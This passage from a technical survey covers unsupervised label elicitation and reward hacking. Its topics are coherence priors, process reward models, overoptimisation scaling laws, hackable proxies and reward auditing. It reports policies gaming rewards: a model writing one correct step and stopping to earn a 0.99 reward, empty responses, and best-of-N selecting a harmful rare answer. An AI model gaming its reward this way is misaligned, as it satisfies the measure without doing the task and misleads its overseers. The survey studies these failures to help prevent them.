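With 1,000 labels and δ = 0.05, the bound is 23 percentage points for a set described in 50 bits and 71 points for one described in 500. Shorter descriptions leave less room for overfitting. With no labels, the formula gives no bound.

The main result, Theorem 5.5, concerns which probabilities to use for measuring description length. These probabilities are called the prior. Designers choose the answers with the best accuracy on the labelled questions after subtracting a penalty for length. Let Q be any distribution over sets of answers, let D̄ be the average length of a set drawn from Q, and let L = log₂(1/δ). If L is much larger than D̄, then with probability 1 − δ the accuracy is at least about

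(average accuracy under Q) − √(2L/N) − D̄√(2/(NL)).

The average length D̄ is H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), where P is the prior. (The published formula has the wrong sign for H(Q), judging by its own proof, but this doesn't affect the choice of prior.) Only the divergence depends on P, so if Q is the distribution that generates the correct answers, the best prior is the one closest to it. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained language model is the best approximation available.

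The condition on L is demanding. For D̄ = 50, we might take L = 500, so the guarantee fails with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. With 100,000 labels, the first penalty is then 10 percentage points and the second is one point. In general, the second penalty is D̄/L times the first, so the theorem applies only where the choice of prior has little effect on the bound. Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and they did not compare coherence with other penalties experimentally.

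For optimising coherence with no labels, they have only a conjecture. Let B be the data on which the model was trained and A the new answers. The rules of probability give

log P(A | B) + log P(B) = log P(A) + log P(B | A).

Since P(B) is fixed, the answers most probable after training are those that best combine a short description with an ability to predict the training data. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that, with the right number of new questions, choosing these answers is equivalent to fitting correct labels with a length penalty. Their argument assumes that the training loss is roughly proportional to the number of errors and that averages over questions converge as the number of questions grows, but they prove neither in general. The training data must also act as correct labels for the target.

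### When the prior favours a falsehood

Much of the text that language models train on repeats common mistakes. Suppose 60% of writers believe a myth that gives wrong answers to ten related questions, and 40% know the truth. A model that reproduces these proportions exactly is right 40% of the time on each question when sampled. But the myth's answers form the most coherent set, taking 0.74 bits to encode against 1.32 for the true answers, so optimising coherence would lower accuracy from 40% to zero.

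Enough labels could correct the mistake, but a bad prior increases the number required. If the correct answers take D* bits, Qiu and colleagues prove that the selected answers have an accuracy of at least

1 − √((4D* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 labels, δ = 0.05 and D* = 50, this guarantees 54%. Now add 100 questions on which the prior gives the correct answer only a 10% chance, even after seeing the other correct answers. Each adds log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. The extra 332 bits push the bound below zero, where it is compatible with any accuracy. The chosen answers might still be good, but the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect it.

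Qiu and colleagues reply that the prior doesn't have to favour the truth on every question. They require the correct set of answers to take fewer bits than the average set drawn from the prior. Without labels, this condition isn't enough to recover the correct set. If the correct set has a probability of 30%, a set containing a myth 35%, and 35 other sets 1% each, the correct set meets the condition because it takes 1.7 bits and the average set takes 3.4. But the set containing the myth takes only 1.5 bits, so it is selected instead.

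They also argue that false belief systems tend to conflict with what else the model has learned. The TruthfulQA result gives this some support, because the benchmark tests common misconceptions and ICM still reached 90.9% with the larger Llama model. With the smaller model, ICM fell further short of training on true labels, which suggests that its success depends on how well the model has already learned to separate facts from myths.

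Making answers more consistent can also spread features unrelated to accuracy, such as style. Qiu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions, each time with the other answers in view. After 2,048 rounds, the scientific answers had taken on the emotional style, and one described photosynthesis as a "sacred invitation". The researchers call the setup lightly cherry-picked, and they measured style rather than accuracy.

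The same procedure did improve accuracy on GSM8K's word problems. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds on the questions whose answers it was revising, and from roughly 30% to 40% on other questions. Early versions sometimes collapsed, so later ones drew new answers from an equal mixture of the current and original distributions. Average accuracy peaked before the last round in each run, so choosing the best stopping point would require labels.

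### Marking the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Training one normally requires labels for the steps or at least the correct final answers, but Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) use neither in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*. They developed their score separately, but it has the same form as coherence, so their experiments are a further test of the principle.

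The method gives a language model a solution with a plus after each correct step and a minus after the first wrong one. If the model gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being correct, the score for a first error at step 3 is log(0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7) = −0.69. The method then puts about 13 marked solutions in a row, so the model judges each one given the earlier solutions and their marks. Training adjusts a reward model to propose marks with a high joint score.

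Trivial labelings appeared here too. Marking every solution as wrong at its first step, or every solution as free of errors, could get a very high score. The researchers added a penalty that applies when more than about 75% of a batch falls into these two categories. Like the logical rules in ICM, this penalty adds an assumption about what the true labels look like.

The test measured how well a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model found the first error in a solution. The table gives F1 scores, which combine accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

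| Source of problems | Each solution judged alone | Trained on joint scores |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

Judging solutions together clearly improved results on all four sets, but on Omni-MATH the trained model located the first error in only 34% of flawed solutions.

It did better at choosing answers. When it selected one of eight answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 60.1%, compared with 60.0% for the same kind of model trained on human step labels. The other supervised models reached 60.0% to 60.8%, so this test hardly distinguishes good reward models from mediocre ones. Perfect selection would have reached 69.1%.

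Gadetsky and colleagues also used the rewards to train policies. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model with the unsupervised reward gave an average accuracy about four points higher than training it with rewards based on correct final answers. A general 7-billion-parameter model eventually exploited both process reward models. It produced empty or meaningless responses after about 30 updates with the supervised one, and after about 100 updates with the unsupervised one it began to write a single correct step and stop. In one response, it correctly split an absolute-value equation into two cases, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99.

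To find out why the failures differed, the researchers trained another reward model by the ordinary supervised method, but on labels from the unsupervised method. The empty responses disappeared, and the policy put its whole solution into one long step. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the training method. Even perfectly accurate labels could not have prevented the one-step answers, because a response that stops after one correct step contains no errors to mark.

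## What an underdetermined reward costs when it is optimised

A reward model learns from one collection of responses. Optimisation then moves the policy towards the responses the model scores highest, which may be of a kind that is rare in that collection. Two reward models that fit the data equally well can score such responses differently, and so produce different policies.

### A response that the data rarely include

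Suppose the starting policy answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 49.9% and C 0.1%, and the true rewards are 1, 0 and −2. If people compare only A with B, a reward model that scores C at 3 fits their choices just as well as one that scores it at −2.

Now suppose that 10,000 comparisons include five between A and C and five between B and C. The population optimum gives C the right score, but a trained model that still gives C a score of 3 looks almost perfect. Its average loss is 0.584, compared with 0.582 at the optimum, and it ranks 99.9% of the pairs correctly. The table shows the results of using best-of-N with this model.

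| Candidates (N) | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.19 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 | −0.90 |
| 10,000 | 3.00 | −2.00 |

With 10 candidates, the model usually picks A over B, as its designers wanted, because C is among the candidates only 1% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, C appears 63% of the time, and the model picks it whenever it appears.

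Regret is the true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy the designers end up with. Always giving C instead of A has a regret of 1 − (−2) = 3. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, adapt earlier definitions by Karwowski and colleagues (2023) and Fluri and colleagues (2024) to language models. They consider only policies within a given Kullback–Leibler divergence of the starting policy, and divide the regret by the difference in true reward between the best and worst of them, which gives a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). With no limit on the divergence, always giving C scores 1.

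A short calculation shows when a low training error guarantees a low regret. Let ε be the average size of the model's errors over the training responses, and let q be the probability of the rarest response. If the model picks C although A is best, C's score must be at least as high as A's, so the errors on A and C must add up to at least the regret. Each error contributes at least q times its size to ε, and therefore

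regret ≤ ε/q.

In the example, ε is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, so the bound is 5, and the actual regret is 3. But a language model can produce responses that occur once in a billion samples, and for these the same average error would allow a regret of five million. The bound therefore guarantees low regret only if the average error is small compared with the probability of the rarest response that optimisation could find.

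### Proxies that never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when raising a proxy reward can never lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, with no tie in either ranking.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because any option that scores higher includes at least one more rewarded room, worth 1, and the unrewarded kitchen can add at most 1 to the value of the alternative.

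That second proxy is safe only while the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can rank a worse policy above a better one. For example, cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 from the proxy and is worth 0.6 to the owner. Cleaning the attic 50% of the time and the kitchen always earns only 0.5 from the proxy but is worth 1.5 to the owner.

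Skalse and colleagues prove that when the robot can use any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If a policy can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction, then for any other pair of rewards, some shift raises one sum and lowers the other. The result still holds when only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies are considered, because small shifts are still possible. With a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

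The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy counts as hackable if some excellent policy scores low on it, even though optimising the proxy would probably never lead to that policy. Almost every learned reward is hackable in this sense, so a designer can't use the definition to identify which ones to worry about.

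For this reason, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the starting policy. The reward model in the three-response example meets both conditions. Its scores correlate with the true rewards at 0.95 over the starting policy's responses, but maximising them lowers the true reward from 0.50 to −2.

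### Rare errors and the drift penalty

Designers usually try to prevent this by penalising the policy's divergence from the starting policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that whether the penalty works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error.

An error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large value falls more slowly than any exponential. If the probability of an error above s is 1/s³, for example, errors above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses. A policy that produces such a response once in 100,000 times raises its average score by at least 10 points, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. Its other responses are unchanged, so the true reward barely changes. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with variance 1, gaining 10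 points from them would require a divergence of at least 10²/2 = 50, which even a weak penalty would discourage.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for systems that build a response one token at a time and receive a score that depends only on the finished text. If the scores are heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, that policy's true reward approaches a value no higher than the starting policy's. The error need not be independent of the true reward. However, the proof shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would often proceed differently. Limiting the range of the scores rules these policies out, but it could distort the target for a system such as a trading program, where very large gains and losses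 matter.

They also have a positive result. If the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the expected true reward without limit. (The theorem also needs the scores to have a continuous distribution.)

Independence is a strong assumption, and it is not enough for errors to average zero. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and only responses with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with variance 4. Nearly all the extremely high scores then belong to this group. They give 0 as the limit of average quality as selection becomes stricter. The limit should be 1, because responses near the top of the group need smaller errors to reach a high score, but quality stops improving in either case.

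To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the distributions looked light-tailed, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have meant a divergence of about 13 for a gain of only 0.02 points. They could not search every sequence, so the results don't exclude heavy tails, but they do make them an unlikely explanation for the failures seen so far. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true quality are dependent, as in the three-response example, where the response with the large error is also the worst.

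### How much optimisation a reward model can take

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true reward rises and then falls as a policy is optimised against a proxy. They defined true reward as the score given by a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, which labelled 100,000 comparisons in place of people. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these labels, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

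Let d be the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. The gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-N reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 candidates, and has lost the whole gain by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

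Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Penalising divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

Errors that are independent of the gold score can't explain its fall if the errors and the gold score are both normally distributed. In that case, part of each extra point of proxy score would be real improvement and the rest would be error. With equal variances, for example, each extra point of proxy score would add half a point of gold score. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

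*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting the objective for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a maximum divergence of K, no method can improve the average true reward by more than

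σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are possible answers to a given prompt. When pM is 1,000, the data limit the gain to 3.9σ, and when it is a million, to 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only 38%. The formula also suggests how far to optimise, since a K much larger than log(pM) can't bring any further gain.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons, and their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy don't show which of the two logarithmic curves is right. For the larger proxies, √log M fit better. Aouad and colleagues selected or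 reweighted existing samples instead of training policies, and they list tests with human preferences as future work.

Their proof also shows that a designer can avoid a decline by giving each response a score equal to its expected true reward given the data. The average score of the chosen responses then equals their average true reward, so more optimisation can stop raising the average true reward but can't lower it. If the designer thinks C is equally likely to be worth −2 or 3, its score should be 0.5, and best-of-N will prefer A. This works only if the designer's initial probabilities are right, and ordinary training does nothing to make a network score unfamiliar responses this way.

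### Equally accurate reward models with different results

Designers rarely know the true reward, so they usually judge a reward model by its accuracy on labelled pairs. Wen and colleagues tested how well this predicts the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped at random, then treated each in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the proxy achieved:

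(proxy-trained policy's true reward − starting policy's) / (truth-trained policy's true reward − starting policy's).

The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the share of the possible improvement achieved was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. More accurate models tended to produce better policies, but models with similar accuracy could produce quite different ones. In the three-response example, a single reward model with 99.9% accuracy achieves 94% of the possible improvement with 10 candidates and −278% with 1,000.

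The choice of test pairs also matters. For best-of-N, accuracy was most informative when the better response in each pair came from the middle of the true ranking and the worse one from lower down. For PPO, it was most informative when pairs compared top responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues explain that PPO optimises harder, so its policy ends up choosing among better responses. Testing more responses per prompt also improved the prediction, even with the same total number of labels.

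These correlations may be too optimistic for real reward models. Wen and colleagues' models differed because of random label errors, which tend to cancel out, whereas a real model may favour length or confidence on every prompt. However, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on its benchmark correlates highly with how well the reward models perform in use. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites several studies that found no such correlation, and suggests this is partly because benchmarks leave out calibration. Accuracy is probably good enough for rejecting poor reward models, but it isn't a reliable way to choose between good ones or to decide how far to optimise.

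One reason is that accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) analyses how quickly training raises the probability of good responses. The speed depends on how far each response's score is from the policy's average score, as it did in the example of majority voting. Consider a policy that gives three responses equally often, and two reward models that could train it:

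| Response | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Poor | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bad | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly, and Model 2 gets one of them wrong. But the initial gradient for the good response is (0.02 − 0.01)/3 = 0.003 with Model 1 and (1 − 0.37)/3 = 0.21 with Model 2, which is 63 times as large. This policy therefore learns much faster from the less accurate model. Multiplying Model 1's scores by 50 would remove most of the difference. A single multiplier can't help, though, if a model's scores are far apart on some prompts and close together on others.

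### Choosing a policy when several rewards remain possible

Designers can keep every reward compatible with the data instead of relying on one fitted reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call these rewards the feasible set and recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss. When the choice is a policy, the loss is its regret. The table applies this rule to the three responses when C could be worth either −2 or 3.

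| Policy | Loss if C is worth −2 | Loss if C is worth 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Always B | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Always C | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A 60% of the time, C 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The mixture has the smallest worst-case loss, 1.2. Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the data for this use. This measure refines the earlier test for harmless ambiguity, which shows only whether the remaining rewards differ in a way that matters. If the uninformativeness is small enough, the designers can go ahead without determining which reward is true.

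The mixture is a strange recommendation if C might be harmful, because it gives C 40% of the time. The method treats a missed opportunity as seriously as a harm of the same size. If C might be worth −100 instead of −2, the best mixture gives C only 2% of the time. A more cautious designer could maximise the lowest possible true reward, which would mean always giving A.

Designers sometimes need an estimate of the reward itself, perhaps because they don't yet know how they will use it. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error may be a reward that the data have ruled out. If C can only be worth −2 or 3, that estimate is 0.5, which is 2.5 from either value. Lazzati and Metelli point out that other methods look only for rewards inside the feasible set. But maximising the estimate with the smallest worst-case error may not give the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. If C is valued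 at 0.5, the policy that maximises reward always gives A. Its worst-case loss is 2, while the lowest achievable is 1.2.

Collecting the right data can be better than hedging. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose A over C 95% of the time if C is worth −2 and 12% of the time if it is worth 3. If the two values start out equally likely, one choice of A makes −2 eight times as likely as 3, and a second independent choice makes it 64 times as likely. This comparison came up once in 2,000 comparisons in the original dataset. Designers can find such comparisons by looking for pairs that the remaining rewards rank differently, as long as the true reward is among them and people can judge the responses.

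### Auditing a learned reward

Designers can also check a reward before they optimise it. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, Wang, Ou and colleagues build a series of policies that progresses from imitating the rejected behaviour in a preference dataset to matching the preferred behaviour. They test whether the reward model correctly ranks these policies from worst to best. The test requires neither the true reward nor a full training run, and it outperformed existing measures in simulated navigation and control tasks.

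The method assumes that the preferred behaviour is optimal. This is doubtful for language models, because the preferred response is often just the better of two flawed ones. The series also runs between two kinds of behaviour that the dataset already contains, so a response like C, which is rare in both, would hardly affect the test.

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2026) use a language model's behaviour to infer a probability distribution over its possible rewards. The distribution narrows as they add evidence in successive rounds. It also helps them find misleading shortcuts in the inferred reward and identify prompts too unfamiliar for that reward to be trusted.

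Researchers tested a method for inferring rewards on a model that had already been trained to be less toxic, so they could compare the inferred reward with the original training. Training a model with the inferred reward reduced toxicity by a comparable amount. This suggests that they had recovered enough of the original reward to reduce toxicity, but it doesn't show that they had found the exact reward, because different rewards can lead to the same policy. A narrow distribution over possible rewards wouldn't prove that they had, either, because the assumed link between rewards and behaviour may be wrong.

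Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, describe a reward in words. Their method, Obj-Disco, uses copies of the policy saved at different points in training and works as follows:

1. Find prompts where the current description predicts the reward worst.
2. Show a language model how the policy's responses to these prompts changed during training, and ask it to propose objectives that would explain the change, such as being concise.
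3. Add the objective that most improves the prediction of the reward.
4. Keep it only if other language models can score responses reliably from its description, and if the policy's score on it follows a smooth trend during training.
5. Repeat until the description has the number of objectives that the user asked for.

In tests with known objectives, the description accounted for over 90% of the behaviour the reward encouraged, and the researchers report similar accuracy for popular open reward models. In a case study on safety training, the method consistently found that the reward also encouraged the policy to discuss illegal acts more freely. Other methods rarely detected this.

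A description can account for over 90% of a reward and still leave out the part that does the most damage. In the three-response example, a description that gives C the same score as B would explain 96% of the variance in the reward model's scores over the starting policy's responses. Obj-Disco has an advantage here because it also examines later copies of the policy, which would give C more often. But by then the reward has already changed the policy, so the method is better suited to diagnosing a completed training run than to approving a reward in advance. The requirement for a smooth trend might also exclude some of the most important objectives, because reward hacking can begin suddenly, as Skalse and colleagues note.
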